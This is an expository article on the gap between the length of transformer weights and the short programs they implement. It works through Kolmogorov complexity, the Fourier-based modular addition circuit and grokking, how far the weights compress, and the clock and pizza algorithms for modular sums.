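# Short programs recovered from or compiled into transformer weights

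## Weights, programs and how to measure their lengths

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in almost all current language models. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, a long list of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Even a small transformer may have hundreds of thousands of weights, and the list looks nothing like a program. Yet for some transformers, researchers know a program of a few lines that gives the same outputs.

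Researchers obtain transformers that implement known short programs in two ways. In decompiling, they train a network on a task and then work out from the weights what procedure it carries out. In compiling, they start from a program and set the weights by a fixed recipe so that the network executes it. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, which reverse engineers neural networks much as a programmer might turn an executable file back into source code. The quantity of interest is the description gap, which is the number of bits needed to write down the weights minus the number of bits in the shortest known program with the same behaviour. Measuring it requires deciding how to count the bits in the weights and in the program, and what counts as "the same behaviour".

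### What a transformer computes

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, and may be a single digit in a small arithmetic network. An embedding table holds one vector (a list of, say, 128 numbers) for each possible token, and the network looks up the vector for the token at each position. That vector is the start of the residual stream, which runs through the whole network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream through a matrix, performs a computation, and adds the result back to the stream.

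Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. An attention layer moves information between positions, using several attention heads in parallel. Each head computes a "query" vector and a "key" vector at every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it (in a language model, that position and the earlier ones) and converts the scores into shares that sum to one. It then mixes a third set of vectors, the "values", in those shares, multiplies the mixture by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (such as setting negative numbers to zero), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream.

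After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each possible output. The network's answer is the output with the highest logit.

Nearly all the weights are in these matrices. With a stream of 128 dimensions, a typical attention layer has four 128-by-128 matrices, or 65,536 weights. An MLP layer with the usual four neurons per stream dimension has 131,072. Together, the two layers have 196,608 weights, not counting the embedding table.

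### The length of a list of weights

The simplest way to measure the weights' length is to multiply their number by the bits used to store each one. Standard computer formats use 32 bits per weight, and *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) treats this as the obvious code. At that rate, the two layers above take up about 6.3 million bits.

The length of a network's weights depends on both the number of weights and the bits per weight. A parameter count alone doesn't measure length, because a single number of unlimited precision could encode a whole library in its digits. *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions* (2026) draws on earlier work by Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk to argue that, when networks approximate smooth functions, the total number of bits for a given accuracy is always of the same order, and networks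 differ only in how they split that total between the number of weights and the bits per weight.

A long list of numbers can have a short description. For example, the identity matrix with 100 rows and 100 columns has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Writing out its 10,000 entries at 32 bits each takes 320,000 bits. In Python, the expression `numpy.eye(100)` produces the same matrix from 14 characters, or 112 bits at eight bits per character. Increasing the size to 1,000 rows and columns adds one character to the expression and brings the written-out matrix to 32 million bits.

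Trained weights can often be stored in far fewer bits than they normally take up. For image classifiers of similar accuracy on the CIFAR10 dataset, Blier and Ollivier collected figures of more than 428 million bits for plain 32-bit weights and more than 14 million after pruning and rounding. How far weights can be compressed depends heavily on how they were produced. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) measured transformers on the parity task, which is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Their code uses few bits for a weight that lies near one of a few shared values, or whose exact value hardly matters. A transformer trained from a random start took 2.8 million bits under this code, and one whose starting weights they had set with the help of a compiler took 870. Both answered every training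 example correctly, and training explicitly rewarded a short code for both. Weights with a short code therefore existed, but training from a random start failed to find them. This suggests that much of the length of a trained network's weights may come from the training procedure rather than from the task.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The comparison also needs a measure of program length that does not depend on someone's choice of code. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints an object and halts on a fixed universal machine (one that can run any program). *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) also defines K(f) for a function f, as the length of the shortest program that computes f.

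Changing the programming language changes the length of an object's shortest program by at most a fixed amount. Suppose the shortest Java program for some object is 5,000 bits long. Putting a Java interpreter written in LISP in front of that program gives a LISP program for the same object. The same argument works with the languages swapped, so the two complexities differ by at most the length of an interpreter, whatever the object. This is the invariance theorem, and the interpreter's length is the "additive constant" that appears throughout the subject.

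Whether the constant is small enough to ignore is a practical question. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, report Kolmogorov's own view that reasonable choices of machine would give estimates differing by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", which is nothing next to the text of *War and Peace*. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) is less relaxed, and warns that in practice the constant can be arbitrarily large. Both are right, since nothing in the theorem stops anyone from designing a language with a one-letter command for a particular network. For the gap between weights and programs the upshot is fairly simple. Six million bits against a few hundred is a real difference in any ordinary language. An 80-bit program against a 120-bit one is not, because the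 constant swamps it. (The 112 bits for the identity matrix already lean on a library in which somebody else defined `eye`.)

A second problem with K is that no program can compute it. The proof adapts an old paradox about the smallest number that cannot be defined in a given number of words. Suppose some program did compute K. Then another program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This second program consists of the first one, a short loop, and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write. If the second program is shorter than a million bits, it prints a string that no program of its length can print, which is a contradiction. Otherwise, replacing the million with a large enough number produces the same contradiction.

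One can approximate K from above by running all programs in parallel for longer and longer and keeping the shortest that has printed the object so far. That program's length eventually falls to K, but no general test can confirm that it has. By contrast, Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff prove that any computable lower bound on K must stay under some fixed ceiling, however complex the objects become. The length of any program that a researcher finds for a network is therefore an upper bound on the complexity of what the network does, and a shorter program may later lower that bound.

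Finding a short program is also significant because few strings have one. There are far fewer short programs than longer strings, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits.

### Describing the weights, the logits or the answers

A "short description of a network" may describe any of three objects, and the lengths can differ enormously.

The most demanding option is to describe the weights themselves, number by number. Much of what they contain has no effect on behaviour. In the simplified transformers of Elhage and colleagues, for example, rotating the residual stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it leaves the network's behaviour exactly the same. A rotation in 128 dimensions has 8,128 free angles. At 32 bits each, a random rotation would add about 260,000 bits of arbitrary information to the weights.

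Trained weights can have a short but useless description. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a code in which the sender and receiver share the inputs, the starting weights and the training procedure. The sender transmits only the correct labels, and the receiver reruns the training to get the same weights. If a line of code can generate the training data, as with arithmetic, the training script and its random seed fully describe the weights. But the script takes as long to run as the training did, and reading it doesn't reveal what procedure the network learned.

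The next object is the exact logits. Shaw and colleagues define a network's complexity as that of the function from inputs to logits, and treat the logits as fractions because computers store numbers to finite precision. A program that computes the exact logits has to reproduce all the small irregularities that training left in them. The least demanding object is the answers alone, meaning which logit is highest. Doubling every entry of the unembedding matrix doubles all the logits and makes the network more confident, but doesn't change any answers. Most of the short programs that researchers have recovered, including those for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face), are short when treated as descriptions of the answers.

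The weights and a fixed simulator, the code that runs a transformer on them, together describe the function, so the function's complexity can exceed that of the weights by at most a constant. By the same reasoning, the answers are at most as complex as the logits, up to a constant. The reverse is not guaranteed, as the rotated stream shows. Some theorems address how small the weights for a given program can be. For example, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) relates a function's complexity to the smallest total size of weights that compute it.

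A program could match all of a network's logits and still compute them by a different procedure. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) ask what kind of description interpretability research should try to make short. Their own method splits the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple parts, so that any one input should need only a few of them. They test the split by removing (ablating) the parts that are supposedly idle, in whichever combinations do the most damage, and checking whether the output is preserved. A program that has only been shown to match the network's outputs has not been tested in this way.

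### Which inputs count

A program and a network may agree on one set of inputs but not on another. Agreement is easiest to measure on a finite table, such as all pairs of numbers below 100, because one can run both on every input. Match accuracy, the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, is then exact.

Tasks on sequences of any length are harder because testing cannot cover infinitely many inputs. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that this makes K(f) harder to handle than the complexity of a string. One cannot even approach K(f) from above by trying candidate programs, because no finite trial confirms that a program agrees with f on every input. The parity transformers show this problem. The one with random starting weights computed parity perfectly on its training data but was right on only 60.4% of the test inputs beyond it, where guessing would give about half. The one with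 compiled starting weights was right on all of those test inputs.

For language models, the natural domain is typical text. There are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so researchers can only test a sample. The match accuracy they measure applies to the kind of text in that sample, and rare inputs hardly affect it.

### The lookup table and the price of mistakes

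Any function on a finite set of inputs can be described by a table of its answers, which takes N × log₂ V bits for N inputs and V possible answers. A program or a set of weights counts as a discovery only if it is shorter than this table, and weights are often longer. For the 60,000 training labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the table takes 199,000 bits, and in the comparison by Blier and Ollivier the 32-bit weights of a classifier took more than forty times as many. A network can therefore be far longer than its program simply because it is longer than the table, so it makes sense to report all three lengths. On unbounded inputs, the table grows without limit while the program stays the same size, so the program is eventually shorter.

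Recovered programs are often slightly wrong, and a fair way to account for this is to add the bits needed to correct the errors to the program's length. If the program errs on m of N inputs, the corrections must specify which inputs those are and the right answer for each. Specifying the inputs takes log₂ C(N, m) bits, where C(N, m) is the number of ways to pick m things out of N. Specifying the answers takes m × log₂(V − 1) bits, where V is the number of possible answers, since the program's own wrong answer is already ruled out. Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* gives the version for two possible answers, where the second term is zero because the only other answer must be right. Strictly, one should also add log₂(N + 1) bits to state m itself.

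Suppose a network takes two decimal digits and returns the last digit of their sum. There are 100 inputs and ten possible answers, so a table of its outputs takes 332 bits. The program `(a+b)%10` has eight characters, or 64 bits. If the network differs from the program on three inputs, those inputs can be chosen in C(100, 3) = 161,700 ways, so identifying them takes 17.3 bits. Their answers take another 9.5 bits, and the number of exceptions takes 6.7. The corrected program is then 97.5 bits long, less than a third of the length of the table. With 50 exceptions it would be 325.5 bits, only about 7 bits shorter than the table, and with 60 it would be longer than the table.

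This length covers only the inputs in the table. Grünwald and Langford prove that when the inputs are a sample, choosing the rule with the lowest total can lead to a worse rule than the best one available, however large the sample gets. In their worst case, the method selects a rule with an error rate of about 36% when one with a 20% error rate is available.

On an open-ended domain, the total length of the corrections grows without limit, so it makes sense to measure it per input. A program that matched a language model's top choice 99% of the time, over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, would need about 0.24 bits of correction per prediction. Over a million predictions, that is about 237,000 bits, far more than the length of any program of a few lines.

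## A transformer that adds on a circle: modular addition

One of the most thoroughly studied programs recovered from a trained transformer performs addition modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on this task and worked out how it computes the answers. The task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, few enough to check every one.

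### The network and its training

The network has one attention layer, then one MLP layer. Its input is three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), and its answer comes from the logits at the equals sign. The residual stream has 128 dimensions, and each of the four attention heads uses 32-dimensional vectors. The MLP layer has 512 neurons, which set negative inputs to zero.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set) and tested it on the other 70%. They used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, so weights stay large only if updates from the training examples keep offsetting the shrinkage.

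The network fitted its training pairs within about 1,400 epochs but still did badly on the test pairs. Its test accuracy reached nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalization in 2022 and named it grokking. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) describes a rerun of the same setup that took 3.7 minutes on one graphics processor.

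### The algorithm, step by step

If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, each number corresponds to an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so sums wrap around at 113 without any subtraction.

The network does this at several frequencies. At frequency k, moving from one number to the next turns the angle by w = 2πk/113, so that counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle k times. For each frequency it uses, the network does the following:

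1. The embedding table converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output matrices give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this is a weighted sum of the two numbers from step 2, and a matrix can compute it.

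The output matrices also add up the scores from the different frequencies to give the logit for each c. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here when c is the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues call this procedure Fourier multiplication, after the mathematics of splitting signals into waves.

A smaller modulus is easier to check by hand, so this example uses 5 + 4 modulo 7, which equals 2. For frequency 1, w = 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. Step 1 gives cos(5w) = −0.223, sin(5w) = −0.975, cos(4w) = −0.901 and sin(4w) = −0.434. In step 2, the cosine of the summed angle is (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.223, and the sine is (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.975. These are the cosine and sine of 2w, so the point is already at position 2. Step 3 gives the scores below, shown with those for frequency 2 and the total.

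| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 |
| 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 |
| **2** | **1.000** | **1.000** | **2.000** |
| 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 |
| 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 |
| 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, 0.377 above the candidates on either side. Those neighbours score low at frequency 2, so adding the two frequencies' scores raises the margin to 1.599.

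### Why one frequency is not enough

With 113 positions on the circle, neighbouring points are much closer together. The correct answer scores 1 and the runner-up scores cos(2π/113) = 0.9985, a margin of about 0.0015. Changing the frequency changes the runner-up but not the margin, because 113 is prime and each frequency therefore arranges the numbers on the same 113 points in a different order.

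That last fact makes several frequencies useful. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both (0.994 and 0.962), but scores −0.65 at frequency 52. Adding the scores at the network's five frequencies, with equal weight, gives the correct answer a total of 5. The highest-scoring wrong answers, those off by 16, total 2.59. The margin is 2.41, more than 1,500 times the margin for one frequency.

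A tiny margin would still give the right answer, but training minimizes the loss, which depends on the network's confidence. The network converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. The trained network has a test loss of 2.4 × 10^-7. Reaching that loss with one frequency would require multiplying its cosine by about 10,000, while with the five frequencies a factor of about 7 for each is enough. Weight decay penalizes the large weights that the single-frequency solution would need, which is probably why the network uses several frequencies.

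### Evidence that the network does this

Nanda and colleagues looked for waves in the weights using the Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency a list of numbers contains. The embedding table contains significant amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network use five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the paper calls the key frequencies.

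On the output side, multiplying the second MLP matrix by the unembedding matrix gives a single linear map from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. A matrix of this shape can have up to 113 independent directions, but this one has approximately ten, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. The corresponding cosine or sine of w(a+b) explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in neuron activity along each of the ten directions.

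Nanda and colleagues fitted the formula to the network's logits on all 12,769 inputs. With 113 candidate answers per input, there are about 1.44 million logits, and the formula has only five adjustable numbers, the amplitudes of its five cosines. It explains 95% of the variance in the logits. When they replaced the network's logits with the formula's, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10^-7 to 4.7 × 10^-8, so the remaining 5% was, on balance, slightly lowering the probability the network assigned to the correct answers.

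They also altered the network and measured the loss again, because a good fit alone would not show that the network depends on these waves. Guessing uniformly would give a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10^-7 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10^-8 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activity | 1.2 × 10^-7 |
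| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10^-7 |

Removing the ten directions made the network perform worse than guessing, while removing everything else improved its performance. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, but removing any other frequency did no harm.

Step 2 is the least tidy part of the account, because a transformer has no component that simply multiplies two inputs. Attention can do some of the multiplication, since a head multiplies the values it copies by its attention shares. In this network, each head's shares are approximately a constant plus a wave at one frequency, and two of the heads multiply that wave by values at the same frequency. The other two appear to just amplify the embeddings. The MLP neurons do the rest of the multiplication. For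 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with products of at most two sines and cosines at a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. Nanda and colleagues fitted these formulas to the activity and did not derive them from the MLP's weights.

The same algorithm appeared in four more networks with different random starting weights, though each had its own three or four key frequencies. It also appeared in networks trained with a different modulus, number of layers or share of the pairs. The formula's fit to the logits varied more than the networks' accuracy did. One network trained on 80% of the pairs used only two frequencies, and the formula explained 63.9% of the variance in its logits, even though the network's test accuracy was above 99.95%. Networks can also compute modular sums with other algorithms.

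### Grokking and the clean-up phase

Once the key frequencies were known, Nanda and colleagues could go back and track them through training. They used two measures. The restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the logits, so it shows how well the wave algorithm works by itself. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and tests the network on its training pairs, so it shows how well the network would do on memorization alone. These measures divide training into three phases:

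- **Memorization, up to epoch 1,400.** The network fits its training pairs without using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** The restricted loss starts to fall and the excluded loss rises, so the network is coming to rely on the waves. Its ordinary training and test losses barely change.
- **Clean-up, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The total size of the weights drops sharply as weight decay removes what the network had memorized, and the test loss suddenly falls.

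The test loss falls well after the network has formed the short program, because the memorized material adds noise to the logits on unfamiliar pairs until the clean-up. Without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a penalty or disturbance that discourages complicated solutions), the networks never generalized. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes three stages driven by the competition between fitting the data and weight decay, but one is memorization and two are generalization.

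Description length may explain the switch. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the complexity of a memorized solution grows with the number of training pairs while that of the general solution stays constant, so with enough data the general solution must be simpler. The results for other moduli fit this explanation. With 30% of the pairs in training, a table of the training answers takes about 4,800 bits modulo 53, 26,000 bits modulo 113 and 417,000 bits modulo 401. Networks trained modulo 53 never generalized under the original weight decay but did when it was five times stronger. Networks trained modulo 401 generalized immediately, without a memorization phase.

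But lengths alone don't predict when grokking occurs. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on random labels and found that they could memorize about 0.785 bits per parameter. They then trained networks of many sizes on modular division. Many networks with more than enough capacity to memorize the training answers generalized straight away, so grokking doesn't necessarily start at the size where the answers fit. Larger networks memorize faster, and grokking begins at roughly the size where memorizing becomes quicker than generalizing. From their fitted curves, Song and Ye predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried grokked consistently.

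Generalization time also seems to depend more on the amount of data than on network size. For MLP networks on modular arithmetic, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that this time scales with an exponent of −2.04 for the amount of data and −0.27 for network capacity. If these exponents are right, doubling the data cuts the time by about three quarters, while doubling the capacity cuts it by only 17%.

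### How long the weights and the program are

The number of weights follows from the architecture, with the equals sign counted as a 114th token:

| Part of the network | Weights |
|---|---|
| Embedding table (114 × 128) | 14,592 |
| Vectors marking the three positions (3 × 128) | 384 |
| Attention layer (4 × 128 × 128) | 65,536 |
| MLP layer (2 × 128 × 512, plus 640 added constants) | 131,712 |
| Unembedding matrix (128 × 114) | 14,592 |
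| **Total** | **226,816** |

As a check, the same sum for modulus 97 gives 222,720 weights, close to the approximately 220,000 that *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports for a nearly identical network. At 32 bits each, the 226,816 weights take 7,258,112 bits.

The table of answers needs log₂ 113 = 6.82 bits for each of the 12,769 inputs, or 87,087 bits in total. The shortest program is `(a+b)%113`, which has nine characters and takes 72 bits. The wave formula is longer. In Python, with cosine and pi already imported, one can write it as

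`[sum(A*cos(2*pi*k*(a+b-c)/113)for k,A in F)for c in range(113)]`

where F is the list of five frequencies with their amplitudes. The expression has 63 characters, or 504 bits. Allowing 8 bits for each frequency and 32 for each amplitude adds 200 bits, for a total of 704.

| Description | Bits | What it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 7,258,112 | All logits, exactly |
| Table of answers | 87,087 | All answers |
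| Wave formula | 704 | All answers, and 95% of the variance in the logits |
| `(a+b)%113` | 72 | All answers |

The network gets every test pair right, which follows from its loss. If it got even one of the roughly 8,900 test pairs wrong, it would give the correct answer to that pair a probability of at most one half. That pair would add at least ln 2 = 0.69 to the total loss, so the average would be at least 0.00007. The actual average is hundreds of times smaller. The network also gets every training pair right, so the one-line program has a match accuracy of 100% over the whole domain and needs no corrections.

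For the answers, the description gap is about 7.26 million bits, and the weights are some 100,000 times as long as the program. This ratio is the product of two others. The weights are 83 times as long as the table, mostly because of the network size the researchers chose, and the table is about 1,200 times as long as the program because addition is regular. As the modulus increases, the table grows a little faster than the square of the modulus, while most of the weights stay the same in number. If a network of the same width could still learn the task, the table would become longer than the weights at a modulus of around 1,300.

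The extra 632 bits in the wave formula describe this particular network, since another random start leads to other frequencies. They aren't needed to specify the answers, because any single frequency with a positive amplitude would give the same ones. He and colleagues prove, for a simplified network, that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the winner is the one that started out largest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights.

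Neither program comes close to reproducing the exact logits. Explaining 95% of the variance saves only about two of the 32 bits in each logit (half of log₂ 20, under the standard code for normally distributed errors). Correcting the formula's errors on all 1.44 million logits would take tens of millions of bits, more than storing the weights. The shortest known way to get the exact logits is to keep the weights or rerun the few minutes of training that produced them.

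### How far the weights compress

The smallest file that still contains a working network is between the 7.26 million bits of raw weights and the 704 bits of the formula in length. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) measured this length during training for networks with the same dimensions and modulus. Its method replaces each matrix with one that has fewer independent directions, rounds the remaining numbers to a coarse grid, and compresses the result with bzip2, a standard file compressor. It searches for the smallest file that keeps the network's training loss within a set tolerance of the original.

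The file size rose while the networks memorized and fell when they generalized. Without regularization, the networks mostly stayed at the high file size and never generalized. The simplification step is needed to see this, because running bzip2 on the raw weights gave an almost constant size throughout training. The raw weights are mostly noise left over from the random start and training, and noise does not compress. The main results allow the loss to change by as much as 1, which is fairly loose when guessing gives a loss of 4.73, but the rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances.

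DeMoss and colleagues report files 30 to 40 times smaller than those from naive compression. Since bzip2 barely shrinks raw 32-bit weights, this suggests a size of very roughly 200,000 bits, still more than twice the size of the table of answers. So the compressed network is simpler after generalization than before it, but far longer than the program it implements.

The difference affects what one can prove about unseen inputs. DeMoss and colleagues use a theorem that limits the error rate on new inputs to the training error plus approximately the square root of K/2n, where K is the description length in bits and n is the number of training examples. They trained the addition networks on 20% of the pairs, or about 2,550, so the limit falls below 100% only if K is under about 5,000 bits. None of their compressed networks was that small. For the 72-bit program, the theorem guarantees an error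 rate below about 13% with 95% confidence.

Later work found the same drop in complexity in a far larger network. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, trained a 48-layer transformer with about 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic modulo 97, where a full table of answers takes only 62,000 bits. They sorted each layer's weights into four size classes and estimated the complexity of the resulting patterns. The estimate fell sharply as the network generalized. By the end, skipping the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 barely changed accuracy. The sorting discards most of the information in each weight, so the estimate indicates how orderly the weights are, but not how long a file would need to be to rebuild the network.

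How far a network compresses also depends on how it reached its solution. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a single hidden layer on addition modulo 113, and controlled whether they grokked by changing the scale of the starting weights. Both the networks that grokked and those that learned steadily ended up with the same kind of waves. But in the best case for steady learning, deleting 95% of the weights reduced accuracy by only 5%, and by the paper's measure these networks were about five times as compressible as the grokked ones. At that extreme, the clean wave pattern was starting to break down.

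The wave structure can also shorten a description of the weights. He et al. studied a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons that adds modulo 23. Each neuron's 23 input weights almost perfectly follow a cosine, and so do its 23 output weights. The two cosines have the same frequency, and the phase (the starting angle) of the output cosine is twice that of the input cosine. One frequency, two amplitudes and one phase can therefore replace the neuron's 46 weights. At 32 bits per number, this shortens the description of the network from about 754,000 bits to 51,000. The table of answers modulo 23 takes only 2,393 bits, so the shortened description is still more than twenty times as long.

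## Different programs for the same sum: clock, pizza and group operations

Small networks do not always add with the wave algorithm described in the previous section. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found a second algorithm that gives the same answers. They call the wave algorithm the clock, because it adds angles as a clock hand does, and the second one the pizza. Researchers still disagree about how different the two are, and a similar dispute arose over networks that combine permutations.

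### The pizza algorithm

Both algorithms start by placing a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/59 for frequency k. The clock then multiplies sines and cosines to add the angles. The pizza takes the midpoint of the two points, which is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

This midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the summed angle. All pairs with the same sum modulo 59 fall on the same line, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc.

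The network still has to double the half-angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. The sums 10 and 69 are equal modulo 59, for example, but can put the midpoint on opposite sides. Absolute values solve both problems. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t, and it doesn't change when t shifts by half a turn. Applied to the midpoint, this gives approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b)). The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The output matrix then gives each candidate answer c the score

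|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The clock's score is just the second factor. An MLP can compute an absolute value with two neurons, one for x and one for −x, so the pizza algorithm avoids the clock's awkward multiplication. Real networks use more than two neurons. In one network without attention, Zhong and colleagues traced a single circle through 44 neurons, whose combined output closely followed a cosine of twice the angle.

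### A pair on which one circle fails

The first factor is the pizza algorithm's weak point. On a circle of 12 numbers, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. The midpoint of each pair is the centre of the circle, although the sums are 8 and 10, so no later step can distinguish the pairs. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so.

One of the pizza networks mainly uses frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Take 30 + 4, which should give 34:

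| Frequency | Steps between 30 and 4 on the circle | First factor |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 29 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 19 | 0.530 |
| 44 | 23 | 0.339 |

At frequency 17 the two numbers are almost opposite, and the right answer scores only 0.00015 higher than the nearest wrong answers. A little noise in the weights would be enough to change the answer. Adding the three frequencies with equal weight gives the right answer a score of 0.896 and the best wrong answers (14 and 54) 0.822, a margin about 500 times as large. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in this network's embedding table, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

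The network's second repair is a companion for each main circle at twice its frequency, where points from opposite sides of the main circle land close together. At frequency 34, the numbers 30 and 4 are one step apart. The companion adds −cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)) to the score, with w still taken from frequency 17. For this pair, the added term is 0.9986 times the clock's score, almost exactly what the main circle lacks. The companions matter more early in training. Removing one after 600 epochs cut accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, while removing all of them from the finished network left it at 99.7%.

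### Telling clocks from pizzas

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they held constant, so that its attention layer could only add the two embeddings. They used two measures to identify the algorithm:

- **Distance irrelevance.** The pizza's score for the right answer depends on the gap between a and b, and the clock's does not. This measure divides the typical spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same gap by their spread over all pairs. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.
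- **Gradient symmetricity.** The pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to either one affects the logits in the same way. The similarity between the two effects was 99.4% in the constant-attention network and 33.4% in the standard one.

They also fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%.

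Zhong and colleagues also mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions. At a width of 128, the networks changed fairly sharply from mostly pizzas to mostly clocks as the share of learned attention increased. Wider networks needed more learned attention to become clocks, and the researchers suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. The architecture doesn't fully determine the outcome, since they obtained a pizza after several tries at a width of 1,024 with ordinary attention.

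Some networks may run the clock on some circles and the pizza on others, but many fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Other embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of those networks' algorithms to later work.

### One algorithm or two?

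McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. With the exact theorem, one can split a large modular sum into smaller ones. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the number that fits both results.

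A neuron that follows a cosine can sort numbers by remainder. Modulo 66, a cosine of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value on all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6, a set called a coset. Modulo 67, which is prime, no cosine repeats in this way, but each neuron is still active on a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to such a set, and several frequencies together identify one number.

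They also prove how many random frequencies are enough. By their formula, four frequencies modulo 113 give the right answer at least a 50% chance of leading all others by 10% of the maximum score. A modulus ten times as large needs six, because the number grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

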